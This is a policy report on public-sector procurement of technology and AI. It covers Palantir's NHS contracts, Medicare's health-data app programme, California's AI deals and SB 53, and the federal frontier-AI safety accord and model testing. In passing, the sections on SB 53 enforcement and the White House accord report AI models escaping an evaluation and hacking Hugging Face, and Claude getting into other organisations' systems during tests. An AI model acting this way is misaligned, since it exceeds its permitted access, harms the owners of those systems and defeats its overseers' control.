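| March 2020 | £1 | Three-month trial | None, because of the emergency |
| Mid-2020 | £250,000 a month for six months | Extension of the trial | None reported |
| December 2020 | Up to £23.5 million over two years | Data platform | Order from a list of approved suppliers |
| December 2022 | About £12 million for six months | Extension until a new platform was ready | No other supplier considered |
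| June 2023 | £24.9 million for a year | Transition to the new platform | Order from a list of approved suppliers |
| November 2023 | £182.2 million, forecast to reach up to £330 million | Federated Data Platform | Competitive dialogue with seven tenders |

The December 2020 order did not require the NHS to publish a tender. The news site openDemocracy and Foxglove, a legal campaign group, challenged the order in court. In March 2021, Foxglove said the government had promised not to extend the contract beyond Covid-19 without consulting the public, according to Digital Health News' *Palantir’s contract ‘won’t be extended without public consultation’* (2021). By June 2023, the software had also become part of ordinary hospital management, and the official notice listed its purposes as Covid-19 and "elective recovery", which means cutting waiting lists for planned treatment.

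### Did the £1 start win the later contract?

Chi Onwurah, the committee's chair, asked Mosley about concerns that Palantir had bought its way into the NHS. He strongly rejected them and compared the trial to a newspaper subscription that starts with a few free issues. Onwurah replied that this approach can discriminate against smaller companies that can't afford to give their services away.

The price probably made little difference. At the rate Palantir charged afterwards, the three-month trial would have cost £750,000, and the NHS would hardly have refused to pay that in March 2020. The emergency would also have justified skipping a competition at almost any price.

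It mattered more that Palantir's software was already installed. After the trial, the NHS placed orders with Palantir worth up to about £62 million before and during the move to the new platform. None went through an open tender, and each deal became a reason for the next. In a written answer published by Parallel Parliament, a minister said NHS England had considered no other supplier for the 2022 extension because keeping the existing one was "a key enabler" of the coming competition.

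NHS England may also have helped Palantir more directly. Digital Health News' *Palantir’s road to the Federated Data Platform contract* (2023) reported that in late 2022, shortly before that competition opened, sources in NHS trusts said NHS England officials were strongly encouraging them to use Foundry for other pilot projects. It also reported that people had long thought Palantir had a clear advantage.

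But Palantir had to compete for its contract, whereas Microsoft did not when US agencies began paying for its security upgrades. Palantir beat rivals including Oracle and IBM, according to Digital Health News' *NHS England awards £330m Federated Data Platform contract to Palantir* (2023). In a competitive dialogue, the buyer discusses possible solutions with bidders before they make final offers. NHS England gave 60% of the marks for quality, 30% for price and 10% for social value, so a low price alone could not have won the contract.

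Quality is also where an existing supplier has the greatest advantage. Palantir could point to products that NHS staff had used throughout the pandemic, and its engineers already knew the difficulties of working with NHS data. The bidders' quality scores would show how much this helped.

The cheap start therefore looks like a contributing cause at most. It got Palantir's software into the NHS quickly, and the company then gained a lead from more than three years of work without an open tender. Palantir might have won anyway, since it had a suitable product and good contacts before anyone needed a Covid-19 data store. If the NHS had put the work out to open tender in December 2020, after the first panic, rivals would have had a chance to build the same record.

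### The 2027 break clause

The Federated Data Platform connects a hospital's existing systems. Staff scheduling an operation, for instance, can see the patient list, theatre timetable and staff rota together. Each hospital trust has its own version and controls who can use it.

NHS England's *Contract explainer* says Palantir may not sell NHS data, even with names removed, or use it to train an AI model. All the data must stay in Britain. NHS England owns the data model it commissioned, while Palantir keeps the rights to Foundry itself.

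NHS England committed to only three years, from March 2024 to March 2027. It could then extend the contract by two years, and after that by one year at a time, up to March 2031. People often call the option to leave in 2027 the break clause (Powell, 2026, *What's happening with the NHS Federated Data Platform?*). To use it, NHS England had to tell Palantir by December 2026.

Two parliamentary committees urged the government not to extend Palantir's contract. In June 2026, the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *MPs warn that Palantir’s increasing presence in the UK public sector* (2026) called for an in-house replacement or a British supplier. The committee's full report, *Rewiring the state* (2026), described the government as "worryingly comfortable" with its dependence on a few large technology companies. The British Medical Association, the doctors' union, had already called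 Palantir an unacceptable partner, citing a lack of transparency and its US policing software. Mosley accused the union of putting ideology before patients.

On 16 November 2026 the health minister James Frith told MPs that Palantir's NHS contract would run until 2029. *UK to end Palantir's NHS contract in 2029, not now* (Stan, 2026) reports that a new tender will start in the second half of 2027 and take about 18 months. Frith called the extra two years "a bridge, not the destination" and said the NHS must avoid being locked into any single technology. He did not say whether Palantir could bid again. In *Government announces FDP contract to end in 2029*, Hegarty (2026) objected on behalf of Foxglove that ministers could have ended the contract immediately.

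A government review concluded that changing supplier within four months would be too disruptive, according to a Financial Times report cited in Novara Media's *UK Government to Extend Palantir’s NHS Contract by Two Years* (2026). This does not necessarily contradict Mosley, who had told MPs that the risk of technical lock-in was "extremely low" because the NHS could export its data and code in open formats. He also accepted that the NHS would need a substitute for Foundry's connections to hospital systems, and that relying on a very useful service is arguably a form of dependency.

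Much of the problem was timing, because a break clause is of little use to a buyer who hasn't prepared an alternative. If a tender takes 18 months, the government needed to start one by September 2025 to choose a new supplier by March 2027, and earlier still to have the new software running by then.

The new timetable is also tight. If the tender starts in July 2027, it will finish around January 2029, about two months before the extension runs out. If it starts in December 2027, it will finish after the extension ends. In 2023 NHS England allowed a year for the move from the Covid-19 data store to its successor, and Palantir ended up holding both contracts. The government may therefore need one of the remaining one-year extensions or another transition contract.

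The government wants more hospitals to use the platform. A minister said in January that the government had not formally mandated it (Parallel Parliament's *NHS England* (2026)). But under official planning guidance, every trust is expected to join and start using the platform's main products by 2028/29, according to an answer in Parallel Parliament's *NHS* (2026). That financial year ends in March 2029, so the last hospitals could be learning Palantir's software as the contract expires.

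The national contract provides funding for up to 240 NHS organisations. To a hospital, Foundry looks much like the free products in other cases, because officials strongly encourage its use and someone else pays for the licence. But the state pays Palantir in full, so NHS England knows what the service costs and can plan for it.

Ministers will also have to choose the next supplier before the best evidence on whether the platform works is available. Imperial College London is leading an independent review, but its final report isn't due until 2029. The government's major projects authority rated the programme green in July 2025, which means it was on track but doesn't show that patients were better off.

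### What companies promised Medicare

In England, the NHS decided which company received patients' records, whereas a programme the US government launched in July 2025 leaves that decision to patients. The Centers for Medicare and Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs Medicare, wants people to be able to collect their records from every hospital and clinic they have used and send them to an app of their choice.

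CMS asked the public for ideas in May 2025 and received nearly 1,400 comments, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *White House rallies health systems, tech giants for patient-centric healthcare ecosystem*. On 30 July the White House announced the Health Tech Ecosystem, with pledges from more than 60 companies. Reed Smith's *CMS announces Health Tech Ecosystem initiative* lists Amazon, Anthropic, Apple, Google and OpenAI among them. *Charting the Way Forward* (2025), a brief from the health research organisation KFF, notes that some signers, such as AI companies, came from outside health care. Federal health privacy law often does not cover such companies.

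Twenty-one health data networks pledged to meet CMS's technical criteria for sharing records, and app developers pledged tools for patients. Hooper Lundy's *HHS announces new Health Tech Ecosystem* groups these tools into three types: apps that replace the paper forms patients fill in at reception, apps that help people manage or prevent diabetes and obesity, and conversational AI assistants.

CMS called the criteria a "voluntary blueprint", according to TechTarget. To become a "CMS Aligned Network", a network had to show that it met the aims in the first quarter of 2026. By 4 July 2026, participants had to provide records through FHIR, a standard format that lets different health systems exchange data. They also had to include doctors' notes and send notifications about appointments and visits. An AI assistant needs the notes as well as the test results because they may be the only record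 of why a doctor changed a drug.

HIT Consultant (2025) reported that CMS also planned to answer requests through these networks and to share Medicare claims, which list the treatments the programme has paid for, as early as the first quarter of 2026. The companies build the networks and apps, and the government helps to supply the data that makes them useful, so the exchange is not quite a gift from industry.

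CMS marked the first anniversary on 27 July 2026 with a Halloween-style coffin labelled "RIP CLIPBOARD" and participants in black veils. Both deadlines had passed by then. Health IT Answers' *One Year Anniversary of CMS Health Tech Ecosystem Initiative* reports that some pledges had gained traction, especially on adopting the standards, while other areas lagged.

CMS had also created a Medicare App Library and a showcase in which companies demonstrated their products, according to CMS's *Health Technology Ecosystem*. CMS can show that companies had built parts of the system by late 2026. To show that it had become a normal way for patients to get their records, CMS would also need figures on how many patients retrieved a complete record in a typical month and how many hospitals sent one when asked.

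### One patient's record

The main federal health privacy law is the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act of 1996, known as HIPAA. It applies to most hospitals and doctors, to health insurers including Medicare, and to companies that handle records on their behalf. It doesn't cover all health information, and a record can lose its protection without anyone breaking a rule.

Suppose Ruth, who is 70 and has diabetes, goes to hospital with a kidney problem. Afterwards she wants an AI app to explain her test results.

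1. The hospital writes her record. Under HIPAA, it can use the record to treat her, send bills and run the hospital, but it generally needs her written permission to sell it.
2. A software company stores the record for the hospital, and a network is ready to carry it. HIPAA binds both while they work on the hospital's behalf.
3. Ruth installs the app, proves who she is and asks for her record. HIPAA gives her a right to a copy. If the hospital can readily send it to the app, it generally can't refuse because it distrusts the app's privacy policy, though it can warn her.
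4. The copy reaches the app. If the app's developer works for Ruth and not for her hospital or insurer, HIPAA stops applying to that copy. The hospital's own copy is still protected.
5. The AI model reads her notes and explains that her kidneys are recovering. The developer's terms now largely decide how long it keeps the record, whether staff may read it and whether it can train a model on it.
6. Ruth deletes the app. Whether the developer also has to delete her record depends on its terms and on the state where she lives.

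The hospital is the only party here with a firm legal duty to share. Federal rules against "information blocking" also discourage hospitals and their software suppliers from obstructing requests like Ruth's. Hospitals pay the cost of complying, while the app developer receives the record after making only a voluntary promise.

If the hospital bought an AI assistant from the same developer and used it to summarise Ruth's notes, HIPAA would cover the work. It doesn't apply when Ruth puts the same notes into the consumer version, though she would probably not notice any difference on the screen. The sensitivity of the information and the size of the company don't change this.

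The FTC can still act against unfair or deceptive practices by app developers, so a developer that promises not to sell health data and then sells it is breaking the law. The FTC's Health Breach Notification Rule also requires many health apps outside HIPAA to tell users if someone obtains their data without authorisation, and the FTC counts a company's own unauthorised sharing as a breach. In 2023 the FTC used the rule against GoodRx, a discount prescription service that had shared users' health information with advertising companies, and GoodRx agreed to pay $1.5 million.

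These rules are weaker than HIPAA because they depend so much on what the developer has said. If Ruth agreed to terms that clearly allow the developer to train models on her record, the FTC would have a much harder case. State law may help her. Washington's My Health My Data Act, for example, requires consent for many uses of health data and gives people the right to have it deleted and to sue. A patient using the same app in a state without such a law has less protection.

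In Britain, data protection law applies to companies in every industry, so it would still cover the record after it reached a consumer app. The ICO could investigate the developer as it investigated the Royal Free.

### Patient access and the privacy objections

CMS argues that patients should be able to get and share their health information easily, and that doctors should have the data they need when they see a patient. Its *Health Tech Ecosystem Categories* describes access that is "consented" and works "securely, reliably, and at scale". A patient may have separate logins for her hospital, family doctor and pharmacy, none of which shows all her drugs. An app that combined the three records could spot a dangerous drug combination that doesn't appear in any one of them.

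CMS can also reasonably use the programme to improve the answers patients get from chatbots. People already type in their symptoms and test results, often from memory or from a photograph of a letter. A direct connection to the hospital gives the model more accurate information.

Lawrence Gostin, a health law scholar at Georgetown University, warned when the programme began that patients should worry about companies using their records in harmful ways. A complete medical record reveals far more than a single question to a chatbot. It may mention an abortion, an addiction or the inherited disease of a relative who has not agreed to share it. An insurer or employer might pay for this information, and a court might order the developer to hand it over.

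Consent is a weak safeguard against these risks. Ruth consents by tapping a button under a long set of terms when she is ill and wants an answer. She can't undo this completely, because a developer that has already trained a model on her notes can't easily remove their effect on the model. Microsoft's agreement with the American teachers' union bars training on pupils' data, but no federal law gives Ruth an equivalent guarantee.

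The objection is stronger against the gap in the law than against patient access. Blocking apps would leave patients with paper forms and separate logins, and wouldn't stop them from pasting their results into a chatbot. Congress could close the gap by extending HIPAA's main limits to any company that receives a medical record from a hospital or insurer.

CMS could also do a lot without Congress, because it runs the App Library. It could list only developers that publicly promise not to sell records, not to train AI on them without separate consent, and to delete them on request. The FTC could then treat a broken promise as deception, which would give patients some protection even though the companies' pledge to CMS carries no penalty.

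## California as regulator and customer of AI companies

California regulates frontier AI developers and also uses their products, whereas CMS relies on promises from AI companies in the Medicare programme but doesn't regulate how they train their models. On 7 August 2025 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, accepted free AI training and tools for the state's schools and colleges. Less than eight weeks later he signed the country's first state law on the safety of frontier models.

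### The August 2025 agreements

Newsom announced the agreements at Google's San Francisco office, according to CalMatters' *Free AI training comes to California colleges* (2025). In *Governor Newsom partners with world’s leading tech companies* (2025), his office promised wider access for over two million students in high schools, community colleges and the California State University (CSU), at no cost to the schools.

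| Company | Main offer | Recipients |
|---|---|---|
| Google | Courses on using AI | Students, teachers, state employees and the public |
| Adobe | Express, Acrobat and Firefly software; teaching materials | High school and college students and teachers |
| IBM | Online courses and certificates; help with curricula | Mainly community colleges |
| Microsoft | Bootcamp on AI, cybersecurity and Copilot | Community college teachers |

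California signed a memorandum of understanding with each of the four companies for up to three years. All four are explicitly non-binding, so no company has to deliver what it offered, and any party can leave with 30 days' notice. The California Governor's Office's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) with Google lists most of the offers as things Google "may" do, and each needs a further contract.

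The memoranda also leave more room for charges than the announcement did. State employees' access to Gemini is "subject to any applicable fees", and so is students' access to Adobe's software under Adobe's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025). IBM's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) offers "cost efficient", not necessarily free, access to hardware and software. IBM may also help colleges update what they teach about AI, including its governance, though the colleges' academic senates have a say in the curriculum.

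Microsoft's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) has only one concrete project, the bootcamp. On the day of the announcement, the Governor's Office said Microsoft had already "successfully delivered" it.

Google followed up with a more substantial offer. California Community Colleges (2025) announced free access to Gemini, the research tool NotebookLM and Google's career certificates for more than 2 million students and staff at 116 colleges. The deal includes data protections that comply with the federal law on student records, but the announcement gives no end date. An adviser to the system's chancellor said the deal would save the colleges millions of dollars.

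### What free access is worth

CSU pays for its chatbot, so its contract with OpenAI helps to check that claim. NPR's *This big university system is embracing AI* (2026) reported that CSU signed a $17 million contract for ChatGPT Edu in January 2025 without competitive bids. The contract covered 18 months. In May 2026 CSU renewed it for three years at $13 million a year, about 15% more per year than before.

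Local News Matters (2026) reported that the new deal covers more than 470,000 students and 63,000 staff, which works out to roughly $24 per person per year. At that rate, access for 2 million people at the community colleges would cost about $49 million a year. The adviser's "millions" is therefore a believable price for what Google is giving away, but like GSA's savings total, it may include accounts that nobody would have bought.

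CSU got a good price by buying in bulk. At the University of California's Davis campus, a year of ChatGPT Edu for a member of staff costs $144, down from $240, according to UC Davis' *New ChatGPT Edu Agreement Offers Expanded Features, Lower Cost, New Terms*. But only about 47% of people at CSU had activated their accounts, according to Torres (2026), *CSU system renews $39M OpenAI contract*. If that share stays the same, CSU will pay about $52 a year for each activated account, which is still much less than the Davis price.

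The renewal was controversial because CSU faces millions of dollars in budget cuts. OpenAI had charged CSU from the start, and CSU still renewed at a higher price with fewer than half its accounts activated, which shows that a supplier can keep a customer without first offering a free period.

### Claude at half price

On 29 June 2026 Newsom announced that state agencies could buy Claude at half price per seat, with free training and help from Anthropic's developers. Cities and counties get the same discount. *Governor Newsom announces a first-of-its-kind partnership* (California Governor's Office, 2026) gave neither the price of a seat nor an end date. California made the deal while the federal government was treating Anthropic as a supply chain risk (Constantin, *California gives all state agencies access to Claude at half price*, 2026).

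This discount is easier to value than a one-dollar licence because several agencies already used Claude. The Department of Motor Vehicles was using it to cut waiting times, and the state's Medicaid agency used it for internal work. An official quoted in PYMNTS's *Anthropic Gives California Government a Discount on Claude* expected many departments to move their existing use to the new contract. Those departments should save money, but a department that buys seats for everyone may not if half of its staff never log in.

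### What SB 53 requires

The Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, took effect on 1 January 2026. It applies to any developer that has trained, or started training, a model using more than 10^26 calculations (a hundred trillion trillion). The strictest duties apply to "large" frontier developers, those with revenues above $500 million in the previous year.

The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an official analysis of the bill, sets out what a large developer has to do:

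- Publish a framework explaining how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risks, follow it, and review it every year.
- Publish a report with each new frontier model, summarising its risk assessments and any role for outside evaluators.
- Send the state's Office of Emergency Services regular summaries of the risks from models it uses internally, normally every three months.
- Report a critical safety incident to that office within 15 days, and tell the appropriate authority within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger.

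A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage. The incident must also involve the model helping someone make or release a weapon of mass destruction, committing a serious crime or cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or escaping the control of its developer or user.

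The Act also protects employees who report dangers, but only if their job involves assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical incidents. Other employees would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law.

The Act holds developers to their own frameworks rather than setting a safety standard for models. If a developer's framework promises that outsiders will test every new model for its ability to help make weapons, the developer breaks the law by skipping that test. A rival that explained why it relies on its own staff could legally skip the same test, which gives a cautious company a reason to promise less.

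The attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation from a large developer, which is less than 0.2% of annual revenue for even the smallest company in this group. SB 1047, a stricter bill that Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have allowed penalties of up to 10% of the cost of the computing used to train a model that caused serious harm, and up to 30% for a repeat offence. For a model trained with $100 million of computing, the first penalty could have reached $10 million.

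### Which suppliers supported it

Anthropic supported SB 53, telling legislators that the bill would "formalize practices" that Anthropic and many other frontier developers already followed. The law would therefore cost the company little and would stop rivals from abandoning those practices to save money. Constantin (2026) writes in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* that OpenAI opposed the bill.

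The committee recorded no position from Google, Microsoft, Adobe or IBM. Companies often leave lobbying to trade associations, and several of those opposed the bill, including the Chamber of Progress and the Silicon Valley Leadership Group. TechNet and the state's Chamber of Commerce demanded changes. Their objections included a possible $1 million fine for a paperwork error.

### Enforcement so far

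SB 53 appears to have led to no public penalties by early December 2026. Its first major test came when OpenAI's models escaped an evaluation and hacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. State officials said the hack fell below the threshold for mandatory reporting (Pho, 2026, *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*). Under the Act, loss of control counts as a critical incident only if it causes death or injury or meets another of the narrow definitions.

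Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 1047, told Pho that Newsom should have accepted the bill. OpenAI also asked California to strengthen SB 53. *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* (Chen, 2026) quotes the company as wanting the law to "be amended to expand safeguards". OpenAI had an embarrassing incident to answer for by then, so the request may have been partly for show. Still, one of the state's suppliers was publicly asking for tougher rules.

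The attorney general, Rob Bonta, has been building his office's expertise on AI. In February 2026 he was investigating xAI over sexualised images, according to The Star's *California builds AI oversight unit and presses on xAI investigation* (2026). In September, three months after Anthropic gave the state its discount, he said his team was "looking very closely" at OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Cheng's *Rob Bonta* (2026).

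New York and Illinois have since adopted similar laws. In November, *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026) still listed better reporting of serious incidents among the improvements California needed.

### The two timelines

| Date | Products and training | Rules |
|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | State begins AI trials, paying each vendor $1 | |
| September 2024 | | Newsom vetoes SB 1047 and asks experts for advice |
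| January 2025 | CSU signs its first contract with OpenAI | |
| June 2025 | | Experts recommend transparency and incident reporting |
| July 2025 | | Wiener turns SB 53 into a transparency bill |
| 7 August 2025 | Google, Adobe, IBM and Microsoft sign memoranda | |
| 5 September 2025 | | Legislators narrow SB 53 |
| 29 September 2025 | | Newsom signs SB 53 |
| January 2026 | | SB 53 takes effect |
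| May 2026 | CSU renews with OpenAI | |
| June 2026 | Anthropic offers Claude at half price | |
| August 2026 | | OpenAI asks for a stronger SB 53 |
| September 2026 | | Bonta says he is watching OpenAI and Anthropic |

### Did the gifts soften the law?

Legislators softened the law within a month of the August gifts. They cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million and removed the independent audits due to start in 2030. They raised the revenue threshold for a large developer from $100 million to $500 million. They also removed the attorney general's power to change which developers the law covers, and limited some types of reportable incident to those that cause actual harm. It isn't clear whether the earlier wording would have covered the Hugging Face hack.

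Lobbying explains these changes better than the gifts do. According to the committee's analysis, legislators narrowed the bill "to address opposition concerns", and the trade associations had asked for several of the changes. *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) also attributes the weaker bill to industry lobbying.

The largest retreat also came before August 2025. Newsom had vetoed SB 1047 almost a year earlier, and MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047* describes how Wiener rebuilt SB 53 around transparency in July 2025. The dollar trials of May 2024 came four months before the veto, and vendors in those trials used models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, according to the State of California's *California signs partnerships to utilize GenAI* (2024). But a six-month test in an isolated system seems a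 very small favour to explain the veto of a bill that members of Congress had opposed.

The suppliers' positions don't fit a simple exchange of products for weaker regulation either. OpenAI opposed SB 53 while charging CSU millions of dollars. Anthropic supported the bill and offered its discount nine months after Newsom signed it. Adobe and IBM gave away products, but the law affects them only if they train models above the computing threshold. A softer law helps every frontier developer equally, so if a gift from Google had softened it, OpenAI would have benefited just as much. Companies that want a weaker law can share the cost of lobbying through a trade association.

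Budget pressure helps explain why California accepted the offers. A college system that is short of money will find it hard to refuse free software from Google. But budget pressure doesn't explain why legislators would reduce a penalty, since higher fines would cost the state nothing.

The AI industry's importance to California's economy could explain both the gifts and the softer law. The Governor's Office says 33 of the world's 50 leading private AI companies are in California. A governor who worries about losing them has reason to appear with their executives and prefer light rules, even if they give him nothing. Newsom said in his veto message that SB 1047 could hold back innovation, so he probably held this view before the August agreements.

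California accepted free products from AI companies and still passed SB 53, which disproves the strongest version of the capture argument, that a government which accepts such products can't pass binding rules for the companies that supply them. The case doesn't establish how strict SB 53 would have been without the agreements. New York and Illinois could serve as a rough comparison, but only with a full account of what AI companies gave those states. Emails linking a particular amendment to a particular offer would be much better evidence.

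### Regulators that use Claude

The Claude deal may affect enforcement more than the August agreements affected the law, because it involves two of the bodies that carry out SB 53. The California Department of Technology sells Claude to other agencies through its purchasing portal, and from January 2027 it must advise legislators annually on which developers SB 53 should cover. This conflict of interest is fairly mild, since Anthropic is large enough that almost any sensible definition would include it.

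The Office of Emergency Services is in a more awkward position. It reviews developers' incident reports and receives their confidential summaries of internal risks, but it is also working with the technology department to use Claude to find and fix security flaws in the state's software. If Anthropic reported a serious problem with Claude, the office would have to examine the company while deciding whether the office's own defences were safe. Using Claude might help staff understand the report, but it would also give them a reason to hope the problem was minor.

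People also move between these organisations. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar co-led the expert group whose report shaped SB 53 and has since joined Anthropic. Ziosi and colleagues also list a contributor who went to the Office of Emergency Services and an adviser who went to OpenAI. These moves give companies a source of influence unrelated to free software, though they don't show that anyone's earlier advice was biased.

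Bonta's office enforces the Act separately, which limits the damage if either of the other bodies is too lenient. But legislators will find leniency hard to spot. Starting in January 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must send them yearly reports on critical incidents, but it has to anonymise and combine the information, so they won't be able to tell from the reports whether the agency treated Anthropic differently from a company whose products it doesn't use.

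## Whether free supply weakens oversight of frontier developers

California has passed a law for frontier developers, while the federal government has mostly asked them for promises. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and leaders of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities at the White House, a short accord in which the companies agreed to check the safety of their own models. Four of the six were also selling AI to federal agencies at low prices through GSA deals. Critics of free supply fear this combination of cheap products and light rules, but it is much harder to show that the products had anything to do with the rules.

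### What the six companies promised

Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, sets out four commitments:

1. Internal controls that monitor what a model can do, and whether it behaves as intended, during training and deployment. They cover cyber, biological and chemical risks, and should keep models from hacking other systems.
2. An internal team that checks whether the controls work and whether the company fixes the problems it finds.
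3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator that assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board that receives reports from all of these people and makes sure the company acts on them.

The accord's wording on hacking came after Anthropic reported four cases in which Claude got into other organisations' systems during tests, and OpenAI and Meta disclosed similar ones. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) describes the accord as making self-regulation Washington's response to these failures.

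The accord included no dates. The White House published some on 3 December, after the companies met its AI task force. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs the task force, and Emil Michael, who wrote the Defense Department's memo against Anthropic, is a vice chair. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) lists what each company agreed to do, with SpaceX now named in place of xAI.

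| Step | Due by the end of |
|---|---|
| Set up a team of its own staff to watch over model safety | December 2026 |
| Engage an outside auditor | December 2026 |
| Make public a plan, with dates, for its technical controls | December 2026 |
| Bring basic company standards for the controls into effect | January 2027 |
| Try to convene independent board members to check compliance | January 2027 |

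Each company hires its auditor a month before it needs any standards to audit against, so the auditor may end up helping to write the standards and then judging the company by them. The auditors also have no deadline for finishing, so a company could meet all of its own deadlines before anyone had audited a model.

Each company chooses its own auditor and presumably pays it. Publicly traded companies do the same with their financial auditors, but the law makes them publish their audited accounts, and a regulator inspects the auditors' work. Under the accord, the auditor reports to a committee of the company's board. None of the commitments or deadlines requires the company to publish the findings or send them to the government. California's SB 53 would make a large developer summarise the role of any outside evaluator, but not release the audit.

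The accord carries no penalties. Trump called it "morally binding", and Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* found no enforcement mechanism behind it. In November the administration still had not said how it would monitor the companies, according to the Associated Press report *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (ABC News, 2026). Outsiders can at least check whether the December deadlines are met.

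The companies had made similar promises to schools and to Medicare in 2025. In those cases too, the government wanted a public task done and let companies decide how much of it to do. The accord extends this approach to supervising the companies themselves. It also provides less independence than Microsoft's agreement with the teachers' union, which requires Microsoft to pay for a study but lets others choose the researchers. The White House could have asked the companies to pay for auditors chosen by someone else.

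Two signers, Anthropic's Dario Amodei and Meta's Mark Zuckerberg, called the accord "a start", and its text says Congress might later turn its measures into law. David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, seemed more satisfied, saying the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety.

### The bills that stalled

Congress had stronger proposals to consider. In July, Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, prepared the Secure AI Development Act, which would require government testing of the most advanced models before deployment (Curi, 2026, *Inside Sen. Mark Warner's AI plan*). Two days after the accord, *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection* (Belmore, 2026) reported that a Republican had blocked Warner's AI safety bill in the Senate. That bill was probably the Secure AI Development Act or a version of it. A single senator can block a bill when its sponsor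 tries to pass it without a recorded vote, so the block is weak evidence of how many senators opposed mandatory testing.

Senators from both parties had also been negotiating a bill that would impose a duty of care on AI companies and let the government block unsafe models. Stan (2026) reported in mid-September, in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, that the draft would also override state AI laws, possibly including SB 53. The talks had stalled by the day of the accord. Everett and Gold (2026) wrote in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* that senators might not even manage to introduce a bill before the November election.

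These failures provide little evidence that free supply weakens oversight. Senators were discussing a power to block models more than a year after agencies began paying a dollar for them, which would have been unlikely if the companies had captured Congress. The accord may have made a law seem less urgent, but the talks had run into trouble before anyone signed it.

### Testing that depends on permission

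The government tests some frontier models itself, mainly through a small centre in the Commerce Department, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). It was recently renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), after Trump ordered agencies to replace the term "artificial intelligence".

A developer signs a voluntary agreement and gives the centre a model, often before release and frequently with its safeguards reduced or removed. Evaluators want this version because an ordinary model may refuse to explain how to make a nerve agent even though it is able to. Testing only the ordinary version could make a dangerous model look safe, because criminals might later find a way round the refusal and get the instructions.

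This arrangement has produced more than 40 evaluations, some on models that were still unreleased, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, which announced new agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026. Experts from across the government can take part, and the agreements allow testing in classified settings.

A company can still refuse to cooperate, or stop after a result it dislikes. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, which describes the centre's role, mentions voluntary agreements and voluntary standards but no power to delay a release. It also tasks the centre with resisting "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology by foreign governments. The same staff may therefore have to look for dangers in a company's model and defend that company's interests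 abroad.

In June 2026 Trump extended voluntary testing with an executive order that asked companies to submit their most powerful models up to 30 days before release, according to Michigan Public's *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models* (2026). The order gave CAISI no role, according to Axios' *AI+ Government*. Wang (2026) reported in *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps* that the administration finished the testing framework in August but did not disclose the document, the metrics or the start date. A nonprofit sued for the documents under the freedom of information law and reached an agreement with the administration in September. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that the administration then declined to produce key documents anyway.

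Five Democratic senators complained in August about "opaque" standards, according to *Warner, Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight* (Office of Sen. Mark Warner, 2026). Without the metrics, outsiders cannot tell whether a model passed a hard test or an easy one.

CAISI also has a budget of only $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. It has lost two directors since April, has stopped publishing its research, and now reports informally to a White House office, ABC News found. Anthropic's estimate of its new discount implies that federal, state and local governments will spend about $670 million a year on Claude. If that is right, they will pay one supplier 67 times as much as the federal government spends on CAISI, which tests all the suppliers.

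### Ways that cheap products could soften oversight

The simplest way free supply could weaken oversight is by making agencies depend on the product. If evaluators found that outsiders could trick a widely used model into leaking documents, suspending it would protect agencies but take away a tool their staff used every day. Officials would hear complaints from both sides and might give the company another month to fix the problem. When Anthropic was removed in 2026, many agencies dropped Claude within days because they had a rival product installed, which suggests that this pressure is still weak for chat tools. It will be stronger where an agency has built a benefits or security system around one model.

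A government that lacks its own experts also has to rely on outside ones. In October 2026, Scale AI published DualChem, a test meant to help agencies judge how risky a model is in chemistry. Scale developed it through a partnership with CAISSI, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026). Scale is not a frontier developer, but Meta, which signed the accord, bought 49% of it in 2025. The test may be excellent, but CAISSI would still need enough chemists of its own to detect any flaws.

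The shortage goes beyond one office. Geller (2026) reported in *White House AI task force faces expertise, partnership challenges* that the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps defend the country's critical infrastructure, had no visible part in the government's latest AI security project. Free products can make the shortage worse if they come with free engineers, because an agency then has less reason to hire people who could question the supplier.

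Goodwill is harder to observe. Officials who like a product and get quick help from its makers may give the company the benefit of the doubt. Company sources told Axios in May 2026 that they were cooperating with the White House on a new testing effort, partly to avoid "more draconian steps" (*New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand*). A dollar licence may add to the goodwill such cooperation earns, but probably only a little.

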